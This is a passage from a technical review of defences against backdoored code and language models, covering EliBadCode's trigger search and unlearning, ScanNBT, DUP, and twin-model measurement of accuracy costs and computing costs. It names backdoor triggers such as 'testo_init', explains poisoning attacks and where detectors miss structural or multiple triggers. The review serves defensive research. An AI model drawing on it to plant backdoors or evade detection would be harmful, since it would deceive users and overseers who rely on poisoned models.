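The third step uses greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm originally applied to finding strings that make chatbots answer harmful requests. For each label, it tests only 6,400 of the 10²¹ possible triggers, so it relies on the gradient to identify good substitutes.

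The second step addresses one kind of false alarm. Even a model without a backdoor has weak spots where an odd name can change the prediction. In one function, Sun and colleagues found that the meaningless name `evalCodeoOpenraught` made a defect detector miss the defect only in certain positions, while the real trigger, `testo_init`, worked everywhere. A string that flips the prediction even where the model is insensitive to ordinary changes is therefore more likely to be a backdoor trigger. The search found a working trigger in 25 rounds at the least sensitive positions, but none in 100 rounds at one of the more sensitive ones.

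Tests that left out individual steps show how much each one matters. With the full vocabulary, the search failed and the ASR stayed at 100%. Without the step that chooses the position, the final result was the same, but the search took 52 rounds instead of 25. Skipping the fifth step lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 61.0%, because the model also unlearned harmless tokens in the string. On test functions containing those tokens, accuracy was 54.9%.

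The paper describes the unlearning step in two ways. Its formula subtracts the loss for the attacker's label on triggered examples, so training makes that label less likely. Its description of the experiments instead has the model train on triggered examples with their correct labels. Both methods weaken the backdoor, but training on correct labels is safer because the subtracted loss can grow without limit.

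Updating only the last layer works in EliBadCode, although replacing only the last layer often failed in *Trap and Replace*. The difference is probably due to the training data. *Trap and Replace* retrains on clean images, so the new layer doesn't learn to ignore the trigger's features. EliBadCode trains the last layer not to respond to a close approximation of the trigger. The earlier layers may still detect the trigger, which would leave part of the backdoor in place.

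### What EliBadCode achieves

Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode on three tasks and three kinds of trigger, with 2% of the training data poisoned. The table averages the results for CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder.

| Task | Trigger | Attack, before → after | Clean score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | `testo_init` | ASR 99.0% → 0.9% | Accuracy 64.1% → 63.4% |
| Defect detection | `rb` | ASR 99.8% → 2.6% | Accuracy 63.8% → 62.6% |
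| Defect detection | Adaptive names | ASR 95.9% → 10.3% | Accuracy 62.2% → 61.6% |
| Clone detection | `testo_init` | ASR 100% → 4.7% | F1 94.2% → 96.7% |
| Clone detection | `rb` | ASR 100% → 6.1% | F1 94.0% → 96.6% |
| Clone detection | Adaptive names | ASR 94.4% → 15.1% | F1 91.2% → 93.2% |
| Code search | `testo_init` | ANR 9.6% → 25.0% | MRR 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Code search | `rb` | ANR 10.0% → 25.2% | MRR 0.81 → 0.81 |
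| Code search | Adaptive names | ANR 10.2% → 25.0% | MRR 0.81 → 0.81 |

The abstract cites the second row, in which the average ASR fell from 99.76% to 2.64%, and gives the drop in accuracy as only 0.01%. The detailed results support the ASR figure, but they show accuracy falling by 1.0 points for CodeBERT, 0.8 for CodeT5 and 1.7 for UniXcoder, an average of about 1.2 points. The 0.01% may be a fraction mislabelled as a percentage, since 1.2 points is 0.012.

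The rise in F1 on clone detection comes from the extra training rather than from removing the backdoor, since fine-tuning on the same clean data without unlearning gave almost identical F1 scores. On defect detection with the `rb` trigger, the models that were only fine-tuned reached an average accuracy of 64.1%, about 1.5 points higher than the models that went through unlearning.

On code search, the repair is only partial. An ANR of 25% means that a triggered snippet that started around 50th in a list of 100 still rises to about 25th. This is much better than about 10th, where it ranked before the repair, because developers mostly look at the first few results.

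The adaptive names come from AFRAIDOOR. EliBadCode searches for a single string that works on all its clean samples, so it was likely to do worse against names that vary between functions. It still lowered the attack success rate by about 80 percentage points or more, which suggests that the varied names have enough in common for one string to imitate many of them.

EliBadCode repaired models without recovering the exact trigger. For `testo_init` on defect detection, the string it found was six edits away from the original. It also worked on triggers longer than the five tokens used in the search. With a ten-token trigger, the ASR after repair was 4.8% on defect detection and 9.2% on clone detection, compared with 0.2% and 6.3% for a five-token trigger.

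EliBadCode also worked on the one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, where the ASR after repair was 2.9% on defect detection and 5.2% on clone detection. This model is small by current standards. For larger models, the paper suggests unlearning with a small set of added weights, but the search would still have to run thousands of candidates through the full model.

### What the search can miss

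EliBadCode needs more clean data for unlearning than for its earlier stages. The search uses 30 snippets per class and fails with fewer than 20, but the unlearning step used 10% of the training set. For Devign, that is about 2,200 functions with reliable labels. A user who has downloaded a finished defect detector may not have that many.

Its assumptions about the attacker also limit which triggers it can find. The vocabulary filter removes punctuation and operators, so the search cannot construct a trigger such as an empty loop header. Chen and colleagues explain in their June 2026 study that gradient searches of this kind cannot reliably recover structural triggers, because a program's structure must follow strict rules and does not vary smoothly. They suggest searching graphs of a program's syntax and data flow instead, but have not built such a method.

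Sun and colleagues also assume that most labels are free of backdoors, so that the attacker's target stands out. Defect detection has only two labels, so if one is the target, there is no majority to compare it with. In a test, the method nevertheless correctly distinguished 6 clean models from 18 backdoored ones, with no false positives, while DBS had a false positive rate of 50%.

They also assume that an attacker would not risk planting several backdoors in one model. If an attacker did, unlearning one trigger might leave the others working. The June 2026 study raises the same problem for natural backdoors, which are strings that change the predictions of a model trained on unpoisoned data, usually because of chance associations in that data. A model can have many of these, but EliBadCode tends to return variations of a single one.

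Chen and colleagues therefore developed ScanNBT, which restarts the search whenever it stops improving for ten rounds and excludes the tokens it has already found. It found much more varied triggers. But there is no way to confirm that a search has found every trigger, and a missed one may work almost as well after the repair as before.

### Why some searches take hours

Sun and colleagues report that trigger inversion took about 23 to 53 minutes, depending on the model and task. Unlearning usually took less time. With CodeT5, for example, it took about one minute on defect detection, eight on clone detection and 30 on code search.

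All these tasks produce a label or a ranking. Chen and colleagues also ran EliBadCode's search on tasks where the model writes text or code, using CodeBERT models trained on unpoisoned data and timing each target separately.

| Task | Example of a target | Search time for one target |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | "Non-defective" | About 15 minutes |
| Code search | Queries containing "file" | About 13 to 30 minutes |
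| Code summarisation | "Close" in place of "open" | 3 hours 54 minutes to 5 hours 15 minutes |
| Code repair | `!=` in place of `==` | 5 hours 1 minute to 5 hours 26 minutes |

ScanNBT took about as long on most tasks and up to 5 hours 50 minutes on code repair. The study does not explain the gap between the tasks, but its loss functions suggest a reason. For defect detection, each trial trigger needs one prediction per snippet, and the loss depends on the probability of one label. For code search, it depends on one matching score. For summarisation and repair, the loss is

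−(1/N) × Σ log p(k | y_<t, c ⊕ trigger),

where c ⊕ trigger is the code with the trial trigger inserted, k is the word or symbol that the attacker wants and y_<t is the output before position t. The sum runs over every position in the output. The model therefore has to process a whole sequence and calculate probabilities over its vocabulary at each position.

With Sun and colleagues' settings, testing 6,400 trial triggers on 30 snippets requires 192,000 runs of the model. If the model writes its output one token at a time, a 20-token output needs about 20 steps per run, which is close to the measured ratio between the slow and fast tasks. However, output length probably does not fully explain the difference, because repaired functions are usually longer than summaries, yet repair and summarisation took similar times.

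Much of ScanNBT's running time may also be unnecessary. A version that stops at the first plateau took 41 minutes instead of 3 hours 54 minutes for one summarisation target, and 31 minutes instead of 5 hours 8 minutes for one repair target. Its triggers were slightly weaker, with an ASR of 6.1% instead of 7.0% for the summarisation target and 5.0% instead of 5.3% for the repair target.

The number of possible targets is a more serious obstacle. A defender can check both labels of a defect detector in about half an hour. A backdoor in a summariser might replace any word with any other, and the defender must search for each pair separately. At five hours each, checking 100 pairs one after another would take about three weeks, and the attacker's pair might not be among them.

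### DUP: unlearning from suspicious inputs

A defender who can collect inputs that contain the trigger does not need to reconstruct it. In *DUP* (2026), Hu, Ding and colleagues described a repair for language models that flags suspicious inputs as they arrive and then uses them for unlearning. They tested it on text classifiers, not on code.

DUP's detector gives each input two scores. The first measures how far the input's internal representations lie from those of clean examples. It uses only the three layers that separate the classes best, because early layers tend to mix clean and poisoned inputs. The second measures how the representation changes from one layer to the next. If the changes mostly follow a single direction, the input is more suspicious. The calculation resembles spectral signatures, but it compares the layers for one input rather than many inputs at one layer. DUP adds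 the scores with adjustable weights and sets the threshold to flag about 5% of clean validation examples.

The repair starts with two copies of the backdoored model. The teacher stays fixed, and the student trains to minimise

λ_acc × (loss on clean examples) − λ_asr × KL(student ‖ teacher) on flagged inputs.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the student's predictions away from the teacher's on the flagged inputs, while the first term keeps the student's predictions correct on clean ones. NAD instead trains the student to imitate the teacher.

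DUP changes few weights because it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two much thinner ones. In BERT, for example, a 768 by 768 matrix has about 590,000 weights. At rank 8, the two thinner matrices have 12,288 in total, about 2% as many.

Hu and colleagues tested their repair method, DUP, against four attacks on BERT, BART and versions of LLaMA and Qwen with about 3 billion parameters. Two of the attacks used sentence structure or biblical style as the trigger instead of fixed words. In 16 tests on film reviews, the attack success rate after repair averaged 1.6% and never exceeded 5.8%. Clean accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 92.0%, but the results do not include accuracy before the repair, so it is unclear how much DUP lowered it. LLaMA's clean accuracy under three of the attacks was about 93% with another defence and between 90% and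 91% with DUP, so the repair may have lowered accuracy by a few points.

The repair can work even if the detector misses some poisoned inputs. On BERT, the detector missed 32% of inputs with the style trigger and 44% of those with the structural trigger, yet the repair lowered the ASR to under 6% for both. Anti-backdoor learning also works without detecting every poisoned input.

False alarms could be a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Across all its tests, the detector missed 6.3% of poisoned inputs and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. If 100 of 100,000 texts contained a trigger, it would flag about 94 of those 100 and about 5,900 clean ones. The student would then learn to disagree with the teacher mostly where the teacher was right, and only the loss on the clean set would limit the damage.

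DUP also cannot repair a model before somebody has used the trigger on it, unless the defender already has poisoned examples. On code, its detector would probably be the weakest part. DAN and BadActs, two of the methods that DUP improves on, missed most of the coding-style triggers in Ye and colleagues' tests. DUP did better than both against triggers based on prose style, but if its detector missed nearly all the triggered code, the student would have almost no examples from which to unlearn the backdoor.

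## What a loss of clean accuracy measures

Papers on backdoor repair usually report the harm to ordinary performance as the drop in the poisoned model's clean accuracy after the defence. If a model scores 92% before a repair and 90% after it, the reported loss is two points. This loss may not come from removing the backdoor, because the same repair might also take two points from a model that never had one. If the model had too little training to begin with, the extra training in the repair can raise its accuracy, so that the defence appears to do no harm.

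In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues combine this figure with the fall in attack success rate (ASR) in a single score, the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is the ASR before the defence minus the ASR after it, and ΔACC is the same difference for clean accuracy, both written as fractions. A defence that changes neither scores 0.5. A defence that lowers ASR from 95% to 2% and accuracy from 92% to 90% scores (0.93 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.955.

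If accuracy goes up, ΔACC is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. A rise from 92% to 95% therefore gives the same score as no change in accuracy, 0.965 in this example. A defence arguably shouldn't be rewarded for accuracy gains unrelated to the backdoor, but a reader who sees only the score cannot tell that accuracy rose, and an unexplained rise is often a sign of a problem with the starting model. The formula also weights ASR and accuracy equally, so a defence that reduces a ten-class model to guessing can score slightly better than doing nothing. If ASR falls from 95% to 10% and accuracy from 92% to 10%, the score is 0.515.

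### Running the same defence on a never-poisoned twin

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when a defence is applied and there is no backdoor to remove. For each poisoned model, they trained a never-poisoned twin with the same architecture, settings and random seed, and applied the same defence to both. They then subtracted the twin's loss of accuracy from the poisoned model's. A few earlier papers had also run their defences on clean models, but none had made this subtraction.

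The main experiment used BackdoorBench's own code to train PreAct-ResNet18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack at a 10% poisoning rate. Xu and colleagues repeated it with 11 random seeds, and each repair used a trusted clean set of 5% of the training data. BackdoorBench does not run at a poisoning rate of zero, so each twin's training data contained ten poisoned images out of 50,000. The researchers accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. When they bypassed the restriction and used no poisoned images, the twins' losses changed by at most 0.35 points.

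The calculation has two steps:

twin's loss = twin's accuracy before the defence − twin's accuracy after it

remainder = reported cost − twin's loss

Before any defence, the poisoned models had an average accuracy of 91.64% and their unpoisoned twins 93.71%. Fine-tuning lowered the poisoned models' accuracy to about 90.63%, a reported loss of 1.01 points, and the twins' to 93.58%, a loss of 0.13 points. The poisoned models lost 0.88 points more than the twins, so most of their loss appeared only when the model was poisoned.

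SAU searches for small image changes that fool both the original model and the copy under repair, then unlearns them. It gave the opposite result, reducing clean accuracy more in the twins, which had no backdoor to remove, than in the poisoned models. The poisoned models fell by 1.39 points to 90.25%, and the twins fell by 2.70 points to 91.01%, so the remainder is 1.39 − 2.70 = −1.31. I-BAU also lowered the twins more, by 5.70 points compared with 3.85 for the poisoned models, for a remainder of −1.85.

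| Defence | Reported cost (points) | Twin's loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

Some of these averages are imprecise. The 95% interval for the twin's loss runs from 0.4 to 4.6 points for ANP and from 4.0 to 7.4 for I-BAU. DER is misleading for fine-pruning. It records no loss because fine-pruning seems to improve the poisoned models' accuracy slightly, but fine-pruning lowers a clean model's accuracy by about a point.

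ABL lowered the twins' clean accuracy by 33 points because almost all the images it flags and unlearns in their data are clean. The loss was only 0.7 points when Li and colleagues ran their own code on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 with a different network, so ABL's effect on clean data must depend heavily on the implementation.

ANP's figure is probably too low. BackdoorBench chooses how many neurons ANP prunes to minimise ASR on triggered test images, which a real defender doesn't have, within a limit on lost accuracy. On a twin, where ASR is only noise, this rule often results in very little pruning. Xu and colleagues recalculated the results using a rule a defender could follow, which is to prune as much as the accuracy limit allows, and the twin's accuracy loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

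### A training schedule that turned losses into gains

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. Developers usually lower it during training so that the weights can settle. For most attacks, BackdoorBench trains the poisoned model for 100 epochs and lowers the rate smoothly along a cosine curve. For three of the 16 attacks, WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, it instead schedules cuts after epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. Training ends at epoch 100, so none of these cuts takes effect.

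The original code for these attacks uses the same cut points but trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs. BackdoorBench shortened the training without moving the cut points, which left the models under-trained. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the three attacks produce the least accurate undefended models in 30 of the 31 CIFAR settings with poisoning rates of 5% or less.

To test whether the schedule affected how much clean accuracy a defence removed, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table gives the models' clean accuracy before the defence and the percentage points lost after it, averaged over 11 seeds, with gains shown as negative losses.

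| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (original) | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 |
| WaNet | Falls (swapped) | 94.18% | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| BadNets | Falls (original) | 93.71% | 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| BadNets | Never falls (swapped) | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 |

The sign reversed for both attacks. Of the 132 results behind these averages, 131 followed the schedule. The researchers had predicted the reversal in writing before they ran the swapped versions.

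Subtracting each loss from the starting accuracy shows why. After fine-tuning, the four groups of twins scored 93.49%, 93.67%, 93.58% and 93.38%, all within 0.3 points of each other, although they had started as much as 3.1 points apart. Fine-tuning brings these models to about 93.5% wherever they start, so a twin loses accuracy if it starts above that level and gains accuracy if it starts below.

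The poisoned WaNet models changed in the same direction. The three defences appeared to raise their accuracy by an average of 3.07 points with the original schedule, but by only 0.25 points with a falling learning rate, which is indistinguishable from zero. Under-training also made the backdoors harder to remove. The three defences brought the ASR of BadNets down to 5% or less in all 33 tests when the learning rate fell during training, but in only 15 of 33 when it didn't.

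The reversal also appeared with BPP, with a different network and on CIFAR-100, where the schedule made a larger difference. In BackdoorBox, a separate toolkit with its own version of WaNet, the learning rate normally falls during training. When Xu and colleagues shortened the run so that the rate did not fall, the twins' accuracy started 8.6 points lower and rose by 6.1 points with fine-tuning. With the normal schedule, fine-tuning changed their accuracy by 0.01 points. Pruning without retraining lowered accuracy under both schedules, as expected if the gains come from further training.

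I-BAU has no fixed level, but the loss it caused still depended on the training schedule. It lowered clean accuracy by 5.70 points in BadNets twins trained with a falling learning rate and by only 0.26 points in those trained without one. A benchmark that tested I-BAU only on under-trained models would make the loss look close to zero.

The formula for DER counts these apparent gains in accuracy as zero. In the leaderboard results for five defences, this would happen in 13 of 15 cases for the three attacks with under-trained models and in none of 25 cases for five attacks with properly trained models. Xu and colleagues also read 48 papers that propose defences for backdoored models, and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depend on under-trained models.

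One of these papers introduced TSBD and reported that average accuracy rose from 91.34% before the defence to 91.70% after it. When Xu and colleagues ran the TSBD code on never-poisoned WaNet twins, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the original schedule and fell by 2.59 points with the falling schedule. The other paper introduced CGD and reported a gain of 3.4 points on WaNet. The never-poisoned twins used to test CGD gained 2.43 points with the original schedule and lost 0.41 points with the falling schedule.

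Someone who downloads an under-trained model benefits from fine-tuning it, but the benefit is unrelated to the backdoor, as was EliBadCode's gain in F1 on clone detection. The training schedule distorts comparisons of accuracy loss between attacks, averages across attacks, and claims that a defence improves on having none. It does not distort a ranking of defences against a single attack, because they all start from the same model.

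### The size of the trusted set

The amount of clean data a defender holds can affect the loss of clean accuracy from a repair just as much. Xu and colleagues varied this amount when they applied defences to ten ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 that had never been poisoned. They applied the same defences to poisoned versions of those models. For fine-pruning, they removed 30% of the channels in each of the larger layers.

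| Trusted set | Images | Loss from fine-pruning (points) | Loss from fine-tuning | Backdoors that fine-tuning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 3.79 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.17 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.72 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 1.21 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.28 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning lowered the models' clean accuracy by 3.79 points when it used only 500 images, which is little data for restoring the pruned network, and by 0.28 points when it used the whole training set. The models had no backdoor, so removing one could not have caused the loss.

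Fine-tuning on 500 images reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but it removed no backdoors. A small loss of accuracy can mean that the defence did very little, so any loss should be reported with the remaining attack success rate (ASR).

Five of the papers that introduced well-known repairs report either a loss of 0.2 to 3.6 points of clean accuracy or a small gain. Here, changing only the size of the trusted set moves fine-pruning's loss across almost all of that range. The papers also used trusted sets of different sizes. The ANP paper gives its main result for 1% of the data, the NAD paper for 5% and the Neural Cleanse paper for 10%. Their headline losses are therefore not comparable.

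### When the model may have no backdoor

The reported cost applies to a model that certainly has a backdoor. Someone who repairs a downloaded model as a precaution seldom knows whether it has one. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected loss of accuracy is

(1 − p) × twin's loss + p × reported cost.

If the probability of a backdoor, p, is 10%, the BadNets figures give NAD an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 2.10 = 0.51 points and SAU one of 0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × 1.39 = 2.57 points. SAU has the smaller reported loss, at 1.39 points compared with 2.10, but its expected loss is smaller than NAD's only if p is above about 77%.

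Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defences whose order reverses in this way, at probabilities between 24% and 77%. The finding is tentative because they looked for such pairs after seeing the results, their planned test of rankings failed, and no reversal held up on WaNet or on Blended, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. The formula also includes only accuracy, and a defender has to consider the harm a surviving backdoor could do as well.

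A defender can avoid much of the loss on clean models by testing for a backdoor first. Neural Cleanse, for example, repairs a model only if it finds an unusually small trigger for one of the classes. In a separate set of 14 poisoned ResNet-18 models and their clean twins, it detected and removed every backdoor with an average loss of 0.78 points. It also raised false alarms on four twins, which lost about three points each. When the researchers forced it to repair all 14 twins, the average loss was 3.40 points, more than four times the loss on the poisoned models. According to them, the search finds a small, real trigger in a poisoned model but has to construct a large, diffuse pattern in a clean one, and unlearning that pattern does more damage.

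### Why the remainder is not the price of removal

The poisoned models start 2.06 points below their twins, so a defence that brings both to roughly the same level must take less accuracy from the poisoned models. That alone could make the remainder negative, so the remainder can't be read as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor.

One alternative is to ignore the starting points and compare the two models after the defence. The poisoned model scores 2.94 points below its twin after fine-tuning, 0.76 below after SAU and 0.21 below after I-BAU. These differences are all positive, although the remainders for SAU and I-BAU are negative. Each difference is 2.06 points larger than the corresponding remainder, apart from rounding. Deciding which calculation better estimates the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor would require knowing how a defence changes the accuracy of a model that starts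 2.06 points low for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

To find out what a loss of clean accuracy measures, Xu and colleagues deliberately made clean models worse, training some with 1% or 3% of the labels wrong and others on only 90% or 75% of the data. The defences undid most of the damage from wrong labels but not from missing data. Scaled up to a gap of 2.06 points, wrong labels would leave a remainder of −1.14 points and missing data a remainder of +0.41 points, with no backdoor in either case.

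Averaged over seven defences, excluding ABL, the correction reduces the reported loss of clean accuracy on BadNets from 2.34 points to 0.36, or 15% of the original figure. Removing the backdoor accounts for 64% of the reported loss if a poisoned model behaves like one trained on wrong labels, but −3%, effectively zero, if it behaves like one that lacked data. The study therefore does not establish how much accuracy is lost through removal. The twin's loss needs no such correction because it is measured directly on a model without a backdoor.

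The evidence also comes from small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In an exploratory test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, the reported loss was 11.5 points on a general-knowledge test, and the remainder was only 1.4 points. The loss on that model's clean twin showed no trend as the trusted set grew. The researchers base no claim on this test because nobody would deploy a repair with those settings. They did not test any code models.

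### What defences do when there is no attack

Most defence papers do not report enough to repeat this analysis. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences report clean accuracy, while 65% and 80% respectively report attack success rate. The survey also found inconsistent names for the same measures, so some papers may report clean accuracy under another name. Most papers do not discuss what their defence does to a model without a backdoor.

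Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defences themselves, three of them only as detectors. They used four networks and three image collections, and included runs on unpoisoned data. The next table gives average clean accuracy in those runs for 11 of the other 13 defences. The first row is the average of the four undefended networks. A dash means no result, and several methods ran out of time on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes.

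| Defence | Type | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| Spectral signatures | Filter | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| Compatibility clustering | Filter | 69.2% | – |
| Metasift | Filter | 12.6% | 70.9% |
| Scale-Up | Input screening | 62.4% | 20.2% |
| BadExpert | Input screening | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| ABL | Changed training | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| PDB | Changed training | 71.6% | – |
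| CBD | Changed training | 44.1% | 31.2% |
| *Trap and Replace* | Changed training | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| NAD | Repair | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | Repair | 39.6% | 1.2% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the averages cover only the runs that finished. On CIFAR-100, for example, the undefended vision transformer scored 91% and the other three networks scored between 72% and 79%, so a defence's average would rise if the runs for one of the weaker networks were missing. This may be why accuracy appears higher with BadExpert than with no defence.

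Some of the ImageNet-1K figures look like failed runs. With spectral signatures, accuracy was 0.1%, the level of guessing, when the training data was clean, but 14% to 16% when it was poisoned. Poisoning the training data should not raise accuracy. ABL showed the opposite pattern, with 69.7% on clean data and 0.2% or less at every poisoning rate. Perhaps ABL's clean runs skipped the unlearning step. That would also explain why its accuracy was so close to the undefended average on both collections and did not collapse as it did in Xu and colleagues' tests.

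The results for CIFAR-100 are more informative. Spectral signatures and compatibility clustering, both data-level defences, lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points when the training data contained no poison. NAD, a repair method, lowered it by nearly 12 points, and PDB, in which the defender trains a harmless backdoor into the model, lowered it by about 8. I-BAU and CBD lowered it far more. On this dataset, the two milder filters therefore reduced clean accuracy about as much as the milder model-level defences.

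### Metasift and the claim that filtering is harmless

Metasift is a filter meant to select a clean subset of a suspect dataset. On ImageNet-1K it was the only defence that Abad and colleagues found to work at scale. Accuracy stayed at about 71% with or without an attack, and the average attack success rate (ASR) was at most 1.4% at every poisoning rate. Metasift's 70.9% accuracy on clean data is higher than the undefended average, probably because of an unusually low score for one network. Without a defence, ResNet-18 scored 57.7% when there was no attack, but about 64% or 65% when its training data was poisoned. If it had scored 64% without an attack, the undefended average would be 71.0%.

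On CIFAR-100, the same filter reduced accuracy by 67 percentage points to 12.6%. Despite this loss, it did not reliably protect against attacks, as the average ASR rose from 8% at a 0.5% poisoning rate to 68% at 20%.

The models' starting weights may explain part of the contrast. A vision transformer is unlikely to reach 91% on CIFAR-100 without pretraining on a larger dataset. If the ImageNet-1K models were also pretrained, in their case on clean images from ImageNet-1K itself, they would have kept most of their accuracy however many examples Metasift discarded, and would have had little opportunity to learn the trigger. The good result would then come more from the starting weights than from the filter.

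Metasift shows that filtering can reduce clean performance, whatever the cause of the loss. A filter determines which examples the model learns from, and a model trained on too few or the wrong examples will perform poorly. The small losses in the code experiments, such as less than 0.3 points with KillBadCode, are evidence only about those filters on those datasets.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. A default chosen for one dataset may not suit another. Tran and colleagues removed 375 images per label from CIFAR-10, but doing the same to CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per label, would discard three-quarters of the data.

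A defender who saw clean accuracy fall to 12.6% would change Metasift's settings or stop using it. An 11-point loss is harder to interpret, because a defender who has trained a model only on the filtered data cannot tell how accurate it would have been without filtering.

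## Computing cost

Ye and colleagues also object that model-level defences often need a lot of computing. Published running times aren't enough to check this, because researchers use different hardware and leave out different steps. Defences can be compared more fairly by measuring every step in training runs, where one training run is the computation needed to train the final model once in the ordinary way. The extra computation a defence needs is then the sum of up to six terms, though most defences have only two or three.

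| Term | What the defender pays for | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Training the filter's own model | Detector size, amount of data, epochs |
| Scan | Running the detector over the data | Detector size, amount of data |
| Retraining | Training the final model again, or in a more expensive way | Model size, amount of data, epochs |
| Search | Looking for a trigger in a finished model | Model size, possible targets, trial triggers |
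| Repair | Further training on a trusted set | Model size, size of the trusted set, epochs |
| Queries | Screening each input | Traffic, size of the screening model |

The computation needed for a search doesn't depend on the size of the original training set. The same is true of a repair if the trusted set has a fixed size. Both therefore need less computation relative to training as datasets grow.

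### A filter and a repair counted in epochs

In their BackdoorBench experiments, Xu and colleagues trained models for 100 epochs and fine-tuned them for another 100 on 5% of the data. The next table compares this fine-tuning with spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, assuming that the spectral signatures filter removes 3,750 of the 50,000 images. In the table, one epoch means one training pass over the full dataset. Running a model on an example takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so the filter's scan of the dataset counts as a third of an epoch.

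| Step | Spectral signatures | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the suspect data | 100 | 100 |
| Scan the data | 0.3 | – |
| Train again on the filtered data | 92.5 | – |
| Fine-tune on the trusted set | – | 5 |
| Total | 192.8 | 105 |

The data-level filter adds about 93 epochs, nearly a whole training run, while the model-level repair adds 5, a twentieth of one. The filter therefore adds almost 19 times as much training. Its extra run is also useful because the first model, although backdoored, shows how accurate a model can be without filtering.

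Fine-tuning on a small amount of data takes little computation but may not remove the backdoor. In Xu and colleagues' tests of different trusted sets, fine-tuning with 5% of the data removed only one of ten backdoors. A hundred epochs on the full training set removed all ten, but would take as much computation as another full training run. Other model-level methods vary just as widely, from about a tenth of a run for ABL's search for poisoned images to nearly three extra runs for DBD on CIFAR-10.

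Repairing a backdoored model sometimes requires no extra computation. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) studied users who download a general image model and have to fine-tune it for their own task anyway. In one test, a single epoch of fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.8% to 12.7%. Users of code models can't rely on this, since when Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode, ordinary fine-tuning left nearly all the backdoors in place.

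The number of epochs is only a rough guide to running time. Sha and colleagues report that 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 took 0.617 GPU hours, while three epochs of their own variant took 0.089. Their variant therefore took almost five times as long per epoch. Fixed overheads, such as loading and testing the model, may explain the difference.

The timings in the KillBadCode paper fit the account well. Sun and colleagues report that activation clustering took 37 minutes on Devign, including 33 minutes spent training a CodeBERT model on the suspect data. On code repair, it took 24 hours 48 minutes, including 24 hours 20 minutes of training. Spectral signatures took almost exactly as long on both. These figures don't include training the final model on the filtered data, which would roughly double them.

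The number of examples does not predict these training times well. The code repair dataset has 46,680 training examples and the code search dataset has 251,820, yet training on code search took only 6 hours 53 minutes. Training on code repair took about 19 times as long per example, probably because the model has to learn to write a whole function.

A scan can also take far longer than training. Sun and colleagues' version of ONION has no training step, but it runs CodeLlama again for every token it deletes. On Devign, the scan took 23 hours 15 minutes, 42 times as long as training CodeBERT.

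### When filtering is cheaper

A defender can filter the data once and then train any number of models on it, but must repair each backdoored model separately. If filtering takes as much compute as F training runs and each repair takes as much as u runs, filtering uses less compute overall once there are more than F/u models.

KillBadCode took 43 minutes to filter the code search data, about a tenth of the time needed to train CodeBERT. If repairing each model takes a twentieth of a training run, filtering the data once takes less total time from the third model onward. On Devign, a much smaller dataset, KillBadCode took 20 minutes, or 0.6 of a training run, so filtering takes less total time only from the thirteenth model onward. But a repair that fast may not work on code models. EliBadCode's search alone takes 23 to 53 minutes, so KillBadCode is competitive on these datasets even for a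 single model.

A filter based on representations can also take little computation if its detector is much smaller than the final model. CodeBERT has about 125 million parameters, so training it takes roughly 1/56 of the computation of training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data for the same number of epochs. The filter works only if the small model learns the trigger well enough for its representations to reveal it, and it may not learn a subtle trigger that well.

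The order reverses most clearly for trigger inversion on models that write code. EliBadCode's search took about five hours for one target on code repair, while training CodeBERT for that task took about 24 hours. If the search and the training ran on comparable machines, searching for five targets would take about as long as one training run, and searching for a hundred would take about as long as 20 runs. On the same task, a representation filter adds about one training run, and KillBadCode adds less than an hour.

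### Searches that grow with the number of labels

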